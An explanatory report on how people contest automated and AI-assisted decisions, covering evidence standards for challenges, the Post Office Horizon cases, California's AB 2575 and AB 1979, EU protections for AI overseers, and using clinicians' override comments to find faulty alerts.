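Here *x* stands for the facts about the applicant, *p(x)* for the true probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ (tau) for the lowest probability the bank accepts. The bank doesn't know *p(x)*, so it relies on a model's estimate, and its record of *x* may contain mistakes. The applicant has a strong case if the true values of *x* and *p(x)* would have put her on the other side of τ.

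Suppose the bank refuses an applicant, and a counterfactual explanation shows that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. If both should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the second applicant, whom the bank should also have refused.

Other explanation methods have a similar limitation. LIME estimates whether each fact pushes the output up or down for people similar to the applicant. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, the model's probabilities are likely wrong for some cases like hers, though the refusal may still be correct. Anchors looks for facts that are enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases. An applicant may think her high salary should be enough for approval, while Anchors shows that another fact about her is enough for refusal. Even if she is right about the salary, the conflict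 shows only that the model is wrong about someone like her, not necessarily about her.

Her expectations may also be wrong. A lender can have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise identical.

This argument is convincing for errors of prediction, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote point out that an explanation can be enough to contest a decision if it reveals that the decision depended on a forbidden factor. If an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, he doesn't need to show that he would have been good at the job.

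However, he may never receive that explanation, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and the employer can choose which to provide. It could tell him instead that he would have got an interview if he had a doctorate. Giving him every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because the model might respond only to a combination of characteristics, such as being both white and a man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that the employer is not allowed to consider, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

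Huang and Grote would let challengers put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the system. The limit protects privacy, since someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Staff who dispute recommendations could question the model in the same way, and would often know better than a member of the public what to ask.

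The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they apply different standards of evidence. An explanation that reveals an error in a case similar to the applicant's can't justify reversing the refusal, but it might justify a review. It is weak evidence even for a review, since most models make errors in some cases similar to any given one.

### Evidence that can reverse a result

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence instead. The first is incorrect data. If the applicant proves that her income is higher than the bank recorded, and the model approves her given the correct figure, the bank must either reverse its decision or doubt its own model. She therefore needs to see the data about her and test the model with other values.

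The applicant can also present facts that the model did not consider. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when predictions are the best possible given the available information, adding information does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average. Human reviewers don't predict this well. For example, the bail judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendations mostly did worse. The bank is also unlikely to have a model that includes the new facts, so the applicant has to explain why they matter and a person has to decide how much weight to give them.

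The third kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally well-supported models give different answers about the same person. Suppose the bank trained 100 models that differed only in choices such as the random numbers used to start training, and 70 refused the applicant while 30 approved her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

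This guaranteed minimum can never exceed 50%, because it is always the smaller of the two shares. It therefore can't prove that a refusal is more likely wrong than right, and seems better suited to opening a review than to reversing a result. If only five of the 100 models refused her, including the bank's own, the bank would find the refusal hard to defend, although the other 95 could share a fault in their training data. Training 100 models may be feasible for a credit score, but hardly for a large language model.

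None of this evidence helps someone who objects to the rule or objective, because the method takes the bank's aims and its threshold as given.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to this evidence. But the law's explicit right to contest, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A nurse or caseworker who disagrees with a recommendation before making her own decision can't rely on that right.

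### Disputes as an exchange of arguments

Another approach treats a dispute as a structured argument between the institution and the challenger. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) starts by distinguishing an explanation, which describes how the system reached a result, from a justification, which shows that the result is acceptable under the relevant rules. A bank may explain that it refused a loan partly because of the applicant's age. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that its use of age complies with its policy and with discrimination law, for example because the loan would run past the applicant's retirement.

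In one procedure, the institution first asserts that its decision is right. The challenger can simply deny this, which obliges the institution to give a reason. Suppose a bank tells a challenger that she can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She can reply with a stronger rule, such as an exception for unemployed people under 25, or dispute the facts. If the bank answers that her identity card gives her age as 26, she can argue that it has misread the card. The dispute ends when one side has no sufficiently strong reply.

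A challenger can start a dispute with a bare denial, so she doesn't need evidence until she knows what she has to answer. She can object to predictive errors, and she can also argue that the institution applied the wrong rule, misapplied the right one, or treated someone with the same characteristics differently.

Turning this into software is difficult. In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer proposed a similar system, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues object that someone would have to write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. The proposal by Dignum and colleagues partly shares this problem because both sides must use the same formal language and have some way of deciding which argument is stronger. They may, however, dispute the ranking itself.

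An institution can use the basic idea without formal logic. Its dispute form could record the recommendation, the reason for it, the staff member's objection and the reply from the team that runs the system. A reviewer could then see which objections nobody had answered. The procedure still depends on records that both sides can check, because an institution can win an argument about facts if nobody else can verify them.

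### The Post Office Horizon cases

Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software was not AI, but its history shows how badly a dispute can go when people have to disprove a computer's output without access to the system. Faults in the software made it seem as if money was missing from UK Post Office branches, and the Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran them of theft, fraud and false accounting. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

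In July 2025, a public inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. According to The Independent, it concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. It also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. The other five volumes will cover events from Horizon's beginnings onwards. The inquiry's chair said in July 2026 that they were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

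The law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was.

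In principle, this resembles the triggering standard, since the defendant only has to show that there may have been a fault. But a lower standard of evidence helps her little if the other side keeps the records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence she needs is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A sub-postmaster, for example, could say that she had not taken the money, but she could hardly find a software fault without that access.

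Sometimes the institution says it doesn't have the records either. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had claimed to have no information about Capture, the system used before Horizon. Campaigners and people who came forward had to piece together how it worked, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

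Institutions also resist challenges to AI systems by withholding information. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes and finds that institutions' responses included denying responsibility, restricting challenges and avoiding scrutiny. It advises challengers to present a dispute as a matter of procedural rights rather than a purely technical question. A sub-postmaster would have found it much easier to argue that she was entitled to the error logs than to prove what was wrong with the software.

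### Should courts presume that computers work?

Until Parliament changed the law in 1999, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case had to prove that the computer was operating properly. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored this rule. In March she proposed replacing the presumption that computers operate properly with court rules that gave people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence.

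The government favoured changing court procedure, and one peer complained in the March debate that its plan left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part. The committee signed its next set of rules in June, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer evidence. The presumption therefore seems to have remained in place until at least 12 June, with the new procedure still unfinished.

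The committee was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring every case that uses a computer's output to include proof that the computer worked. The concern is reasonable because many prosecutions rely on phone records, card payments or other routine data. The Ministry of Justice had suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding evidence that a device merely records. The reform would then have covered a shortfall calculated by Horizon but not an ordinary video recording.

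A court could also keep the presumption for undisputed evidence and drop it once a defendant gives a specific reason for doubt. The defendant would then get the relevant logs, and the prosecution would have to show that the system had worked. In March, Baroness Kidron asked the government how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. An employer can solve this problem for its own staff more easily than a court can. If a nurse says what she thinks a sepsis alert has missed, the hospital can show her the data the model used and have its technical team answer her.

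## Retaliation, liability and workload: what makes staff object or stay silent

Staff who notice an error also consider what could happen to them if they object. A nurse may say nothing about a sepsis alert even when the hospital shows her the data behind it and names someone to hear her objection. Melissa Beebe was sure that her patient's alert was wrong, but she drew his blood because she believed she could be disciplined for overriding it.

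Suppose a nurse considered only her own position. She could be blamed for an override that turns out to be mistaken, or for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and the override also takes extra work. Overriding is the safer choice for her only when

**chance that the recommendation is wrong > (blame for a mistaken override + extra work) / (blame for a mistaken override + blame for following a wrong recommendation)**

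With blame and work measured in the same arbitrary units, the threshold changes a good deal:

| Blame for a mistaken override | Blame for following a wrong recommendation | Extra work | Chance of error at which overriding becomes safer for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 30 | 30 | 2 | 53% |

A nurse who would face serious consequences for a mistaken objection has a reason to wait until she is nearly certain the AI's recommendation is wrong. But the patient may need someone to object when the chance of error is only 10%. Most nurses care about their patients and will speak up sooner.

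The last row shows that a hospital can make overriding look safer by punishing compliance just as severely, but then staff face serious blame whatever they do. California Assemblymember Liz Ortega described this "double bind" to Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575*, after nurses and other health workers told her that their bosses expected them to follow AI output.

### Time targets and extra work

Time pressure can keep staff from objecting even where nobody threatens them. A caseworker with seven hours to decide 40 cases, at ten minutes each, would have 20 minutes to spare. If an override took another 15 minutes of writing and phone calls, she could manage one a day. If four of the 40 recommendations were wrong, she would have to miss her target or let three of them through. If she met the target, her manager would see an override rate of 2.5% and might conclude that the system is rarely wrong.

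The agency could fix this by counting a disputed case as more than one case towards her target. Shortening the form would help too.

Disagreeing with an AI system's draft takes work. An emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, told Capitol Weekly that an AI tool for clinical notes reduced paperwork but usually needed corrections. The physician often wanted to delete much of what it suggested about diagnosis and treatment. Sarah Rahman, a physician and chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, was more positive about a similar tool. She said the mental effort it saved let her give better care and ask patients questions she would otherwise have had no time for. The same software can therefore free up time for checking one kind of output while adding another that needs checking.

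### Targets tied to the algorithm's own prediction

A target does more damage if it measures how closely staff follow the algorithm. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported on such a target at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated how long older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, later tightened this to 1%, and could discipline or dismiss those who missed the target.

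One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could approve a longer stay for one patient but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. Whether the target applied to each stay or to her average, her employer would be treating agreement with the prediction as good work, even when the prediction was wrong. She might be formally allowed to override the prediction and still lose her job for doing so.

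UnitedHealth denied that nH Predict made coverage decisions. The company said the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That doesn't settle the dispute if staff had to stay close to the tool's prediction.

Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. They alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the first figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests partly on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether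 the allegations were true.

### Blame after an override and after compliance

Staff can also face a lawsuit whichever choice they make. A patient who comes to harm can argue that the physician should have listened to the AI or that she should have seen through it:

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The physician followed it | No error from the recommendation | The patient says she should have overridden it |
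| The physician overrode it | The patient says she should have followed it | The override prevented an error |

A physician's liability depends on more than whether she agreed with the AI. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* describes the standard of care as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians would ordinarily use in the same circumstances. A physician can meet this standard and still be wrong. But jurors know that the patient was harmed, and they can compare her decision with the AI's output.

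In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly soften their judgment.

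A physician who cares only about liability has a clear reason to follow an AI that recommends the usual treatment. She has less reason to resist an AI that recommends an unusual one, although wrong recommendations of that kind may be the most dangerous.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain-bleed case. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, a fall from 56% that was small enough to be due to chance.

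This result about harm after an override matters to any institution that keeps a record of disagreements. The arbitration panels in Warren and colleagues' breast screening study overruled about 25 false alarms for every correct AI recall they dismissed. If those had been real decisions in a US hospital, a jury would have heard only the cases of women with cancer, one at a time, each with a record showing that the AI had been right. Telling the jury how many false alarms the same system raised would put the panel's decision in context. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

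Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, without the competing expert witnesses and group deliberation of a real trial, so the percentages don't measure the odds of losing a lawsuit. The experiments also offer little evidence about nurses, who may worry more about their manager than about a jury.

### What AB 2575 would have done

In February 2026 Ortega introduced California bill AB 2575, which addressed both discipline and liability. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), covered AI systems that help with decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment.

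The first part protected workers from retaliation. An employer could not punish or discriminate against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" her override of a system's output or her reliance on it. The protection applied only if she was using her professional judgement within her scope of practice, the work her licence or role allows. If her employer punished her anyway, she could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief and issue a citation.

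Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except for any policy that required them to accept an output or refrain from overriding it. Without that exception, a hospital could have made the protection worthless by forbidding overrides in a written procedure and punishing staff who broke it. It was less clear whether the exception would have covered a rule requiring a physician's approval before an override, like the one Beebe described.

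The protection may also have missed some of the people who most needed it. An earlier draft, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), covered a worker's "request to override" as well as an override, but the committee's amendments removed those words. Without them, the bill might not have covered someone like Adam Hart, who could only object and refuse. A hospital could have said it was disciplining such a nurse for disobeying the charge nurse, not for overriding the alert.

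The second part of the bill would have barred those who developed, modified, selected or deployed a system from arguing in a lawsuit that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's fault and the harm. For example, if a faulty model recommended ten times the right dose and a nurse gave it, the developer could use this defence to argue that it owes nothing because the nurse should have caught the error.

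The bill would have stopped the developer from avoiding all liability that way, but the developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. A jury might have held her 40% responsible and the developer 60%. Developers could also have shown that they took reasonable precautions, such as warning hospitals about the system's limits. The clause would have limited how much blame others could shift to staff, but it would not have given staff immunity. California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so the bill would have blocked a second way to avoid responsibility.

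### The nurses' case and the hospitals' case

Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to warn doctors and the hospital when they think something would not benefit a patient. A nurse who fears punishment for disagreeing with an alert may fail to do so. Sandy Reding, the association's president, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside, and that employers want nurses to stay quiet when machines override their judgment.

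Comsti also complained that nurses often don't know what information a tool uses and so can't check its output. The bill's April version would have required hospitals to tell staff about each system's inputs, training data, testing and known risks. The June version, according to the text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have required only a shorter summary, and only when staff asked for it. The final version protected nurses who disagreed with an output but dropped all the disclosure duties, which would have helped them find out whether the output was wrong.

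A coalition of hospitals, physicians' groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators dated 18 August, mainly objected that the bill would let workers override a system without review or supervision, let them disregard potentially life-saving information, and expose hospitals to liability for trying to correct a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline.

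The third objection is the most serious. Some overrides are mistakes, and a patient whose nurse wrongly ignored a sepsis alert needs the hospital to respond. David Simon, a senior vice president at the association, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

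The final text supports Ortega on this point. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for withholding treatment that any careful nurse would have given, but not merely because the computer had recommended it. The California Hospital Association's later summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, says the bill would have barred adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". This is true only if the override was the sole reason for the action. Harm alone doesn't prove that a decision was careless, whether or not an AI was involved.

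Still, the wording could not remove the hospitals' worry that a manager who expects a complaint to the Labor Commissioner may avoid reviewing overrides at all, including the dangerous ones. A hospital could reduce this risk by separating reviews that help staff learn from those that can lead to discipline. It could also review some cases in which staff followed a wrong recommendation, so that reviews don't look like punishment for disagreeing.

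Cost was a further objection. The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that the bill would cost it $3 million to $7 million a year, and the public health department expected to spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million. These estimates date from July, when the bill still included disclosure duties that the state would have to enforce, so the final version would presumably have cost less. Opponents also said that hospitals facing federal cuts could not afford new restrictions on tools that might save money. Rahman, who agreed with the bill's intent, thought it treated low-risk and high-risk tools too much alike.

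### The veto

The Assembly approved the final version by 51 votes to 16 on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. Bihorac reports that the veto message did not mention the other half of the bill, the limit on the failure-to-override defence.

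The legislature had tried to meet the objection about expertise. Under the bill, the Commissioner only had to decide why the employer had punished the worker. She did not have to make a final ruling on whether the worker had met the standard of care, and her findings would not settle a malpractice case or a licensing decision.

Sometimes the Commissioner could tell, without any clinical knowledge, whether a hospital's stated reason for dismissing a nurse was genuine. Suppose two nurses make the same mistake with fluids, one against an AI alert and the other against a printed protocol, and the hospital dismisses only the first. This suggests that it really dismissed her for overriding the alert. But often there will be no second nurse to compare. If the hospital says a nurse's care was dangerous and she says it was sound, the Commissioner can hardly judge whether the hospital's explanation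 is genuine without some idea of who is right.

Newsom therefore had a point, but it supports changing who answers the clinical question more than leaving staff without protection. The Commissioner could ask the nursing or medical board whether the care was acceptable and then decide the employment question herself. This would take longer, so the power to order temporary relief would become more important for a nurse who has lost her pay.

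A hospital can adopt the same rule without a new law. It can promise in writing that an override will never be the sole reason for discipline, and let a clinician from outside the nurse's department judge any complaint about the care she gave. This promise is weaker than a statute because the hospital can withdraw it and decides for itself whether it has kept it.

### AB 1979, signed the same day

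Newsom did sign another bill that the nurses had sponsored, Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals retain their independent judgement when an AI system informs care, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Bihorac says the law also bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed professionals.

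| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Licensed health professionals | Workers providing direct patient care |
| Duty on the employer | Take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | Do not retaliate solely because someone overrode or relied on an output |
| Protection for a worker who disagrees | A general right to exercise judgement | A complaint to the Labor Commissioner |
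| Effect on lawsuits over harm | Leaves the failure-to-override defence alone | Removes that defence for developers and deployers |

In an earlier alert to legislators, the California Hospital Association objected to a stricter version that included a duty to "ensure" that professionals exercised independent judgement, because it would have made the hospital answerable for something only the clinician could do. A duty to take reasonable steps is easier to meet, and the association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* records that the group became neutral after the amendments.

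*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the new health laws under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". For nurses, Beebe's case suggests that an employer can commit in writing to respecting their judgement without convincing them that it will. A hospital might count a written assurance that nurses may override an alert as a reasonable step under AB 1979. It would do more for staff if it also told them about cases in which a nurse had overridden an alert, turned out to be wrong and kept her job.

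Two other laws signed that day help a little. One requires developers to tell hospitals what their clinical systems are for, how they tested them for bias and what data they used. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this, because developers have generally been unwilling to provide such information. But the information goes to the hospital, so a nurse will benefit only if somebody passes it on.

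The other law stops employers from relying on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss someone. If software flagged a nurse for overriding recommendations too often, a person would have to review her case, but that person could still reach the same conclusion. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that she has struggled with technology that scores her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. She called the new laws a big win but was unhappy about the vetoes. Unions had won seven of the nine AI bills on their list, and the two vetoed bills concerned health care.

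### Protection for overseers in the EU

EU law already gives a different group of workers a version of the protection that Newsom vetoed. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers digital labour platforms, such as those for food delivery and taxi rides, which use software to assign jobs, monitor workers and suspend their accounts. Platforms must have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee these systems and override automated decisions. The directive protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

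This wording is broader than California's in one respect. AB 2575 applied only when the override was the sole reason for the punishment, so an employer with another genuine reason might have escaped it. The directive has no such condition, although an overseer would still have to connect the punishment to her oversight work. But the directive's scope is much narrower. It helps an employee who reinstates a courier the software suspended, but not a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert.

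Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself create duties for a private employer, so if a country is late, an overseer there can't simply rely on the directive's text against the platform that employs her.

The EU's AI Act covers hospitals, welfare agencies and police forces, but it gives limited protection to the people who oversee AI there. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to examine a doubtful recommendation, which would make an impossible time target hard to defend. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its rules. But overriding a recommendation is usually a decision about one patient or file, not a report of a breach, and the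 Act does not specifically ban punishing staff for it.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, an employee who is punished for overriding a system will mostly have to rely on national employment law, her contract or her union.

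## Using disputes to find and correct faults in the system

A nurse who overrides a bad alert protects one patient, but the next nurse will get the same alert unless somebody corrects the system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a successful challenge to an AI decision should lead to correcting the rule as well as the outcome.

After an institution accepts an objection, it still has to work out what to correct. Suppose a hospital accepts that its sepsis alert led to the wrong treatment for a dialysis patient. If she did have sepsis, the hospital should change the fluid order attached to the alert and leave the alert alone. If the system never received her dialysis status, the fault is in its data. If the system flags far too many dialysis patients, it may need a higher threshold for them, or a new model. Whoever investigates needs a record of what the system received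 and displayed at the time.

### From an objection to a correction

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review procedure modelled on the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. A clinician who spots an error or near miss fills in a form with the AI's input and output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or possible harm. Investigators then add technical details such as the model version, settings and logs. A review can go ahead without these details, but a hospital that cannot establish which version was running may have to correct its record-keeping too.

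In one illustrative case, a language model recommends refilling a prescription for daily methotrexate because the patient's pill bottle is labeled that way. People with rheumatoid arthritis normally take this drug weekly, and daily doses can be fatal. A physician who notices can correct the dose for this patient. The review would add an automatic check on the frequency of every methotrexate prescription and have a pharmacist review high-risk refills. Neither measure requires changing the language model, so both would still work if the supplier replaced it.

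Mui and colleagues want every correction to have a named owner and a deadline. They also want the reviewers to be independent of the AI's developers and vendor, report to the hospital's existing safety committee, and have a set threshold for involving senior management or regulators. Nobody has yet tested the procedure prospectively. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the paper, so their agreement is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle real cases.

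A hospital also has to decide in advance who may suspend a tool. One confirmed recommendation of daily methotrexate justifies switching off methotrexate recommendations the same day, and a named clinician on duty should be able to order this without waiting for a committee. Suspending only the affected function is often better than suspending the whole tool, because switching off a sepsis alert also removes its correct warnings. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automated decision-making altogether. This is hard if the agency has kept no other way to process its cases.

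The person who objected should hear what the investigators found and what has changed. If the investigators concluded that the alert was right, she needs to know that, or she may override it again. If she hears nothing, she may not bother to report the next fault.

### Finding broken alerts in angry comments

Hospitals already hold many objections that nobody reads. Clinicians who override an alert can often type a reason, but the text may go into an audit log and never reach the people who maintain the alert. At Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group, a student researcher happened to notice that some of these comments were furious, which led to *Cranky comments*, a 2018 study by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues.

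Researchers examined 120 rule-based alerts, each with at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each alert, they checked up to 50 comments against the patients' charts and the alert's logic. They called an alert broken if it had appeared at least once when, under its own rule, it should not have. Sixty-two alerts were broken, and another 13 ignored important information in the chart. These 75 made up 27% of the 282 alerts in use, and the true share could be higher because the researchers did not investigate alerts with fewer than ten comments.

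The comments often helped locate the fault. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a common heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The system classed carvedilol as an alpha/beta blocker, and the rule did not include that class. Another alert warned of missing or low potassium results whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the maintenance team corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

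Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing which alerts to investigate first. Picking 20 at random would find about 12 faulty ones. Picking the 20 that attracted comments most often found only eight. A list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation found 16, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17. The content of the comments was therefore a much better guide than their frequency. Partners now emails the maintenance team every comment from the previous day and highlights those that suggest irritation.

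Disputes help to find faults only if staff write something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found that staff gave no reason for 38% of overrides. The most common choice from the menu, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which doesn't identify a fault. Staff typed their own text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Making the text box compulsory could just produce more meaningless entries.

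### Alerts that never appear

Nobody can override an alert that fails to appear. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual number with the number expected from normal periods.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | How the fault came to light |
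|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | 9,774 missing alerts between 2009 and 2013 | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | An apparently accidental edit | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | Researchers graphed the daily number of alerts |
| Reminders of many kinds | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Many users complained |
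| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained |

Users quickly noticed the extra alerts, which included a suggested mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, but the missing ones went unnoticed for years. The failure of the lead-test alert was easy to spot on a graph because the alert stopped abruptly. The thyroid alert declined gradually because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and continued to trigger it.

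Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about faults that safety leaders and developers did not know about. The hospital's change log had no entry for the lead-test alert since 2006, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a later study by Wright, Ai and colleagues, collected 68 faults from 14 US sites. Users reported 37 of them, reviews of alert counts revealed 17, and override comments revealed five. Only one site supplied comments, so these numbers don't show that comments are a poor source. In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had been faulty since its launch. A graph of alert counts may show nothing unusual about such an alert, because it never had a normal period for comparison, but comments can still reveal the fault.

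### A weekly check on overrides

A hospital can also watch for unusual numbers of overrides. Suppose an AI system makes 500 recommendations a week and staff usually override 4% of them, or 20. If the overrides are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how much the weekly number normally varies, is

**√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4**

Three standard deviations above the average of 20 overrides a week is just over 33, so the hospital should investigate any week with 34 or more. Chance alone would produce such a week about once every nine years for one system, but a hospital that watched 50 similar systems would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. In practice, overrides tend to cluster because one sceptical physician may account for several, so the hospital should check the limit against its own past weeks.

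This check can miss slow drift. If a fault raises the override rate to 5%, staff will override about 25 recommendations a week, and most weeks will stay below the limit of 34. The change is easier to see in a 13-week total. At the usual 4% rate, the expected total is 260 with a standard deviation of about 16, which puts the limit at 308. A 5% rate would produce about 325. The hospital should keep comparing against the original 4%, because if it recalculates the usual rate every quarter, the drift will become part of the baseline.

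The check can also miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose ten of the 500 recommendations are for dialysis patients and all ten are wrong. Even if staff override every one, the total number of overrides rises only to about 30. A separate count for dialysis patients would show ten overrides where the hospital expected fewer than one, but somebody has to think of making that count. They could think of it after reading a few comments that mention dialysis.

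Overrides can rise without a fault in the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system. Overrides of one alert, which warns that a patient's isolation precautions don't match an infection, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic, but interviews with clinical staff linked the rise partly to the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The alert no longer suited the hospital's practice, and staff could not have discovered this from the code alone.

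Eight other alerts at Mayo had steady override rates averaging 95%. A check for sudden changes would not detect them, although several had design problems. One appeared whenever a physician started reviewing a patient's medications before the pharmacist had finished.

### Machine-learning tools and language models

The alerts that Aaron and Wright studied follow written rules, so a maintenance team can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Machine-learning models have no such rules to rewrite, and there is less evidence that staff comments lead to repairs in these models.

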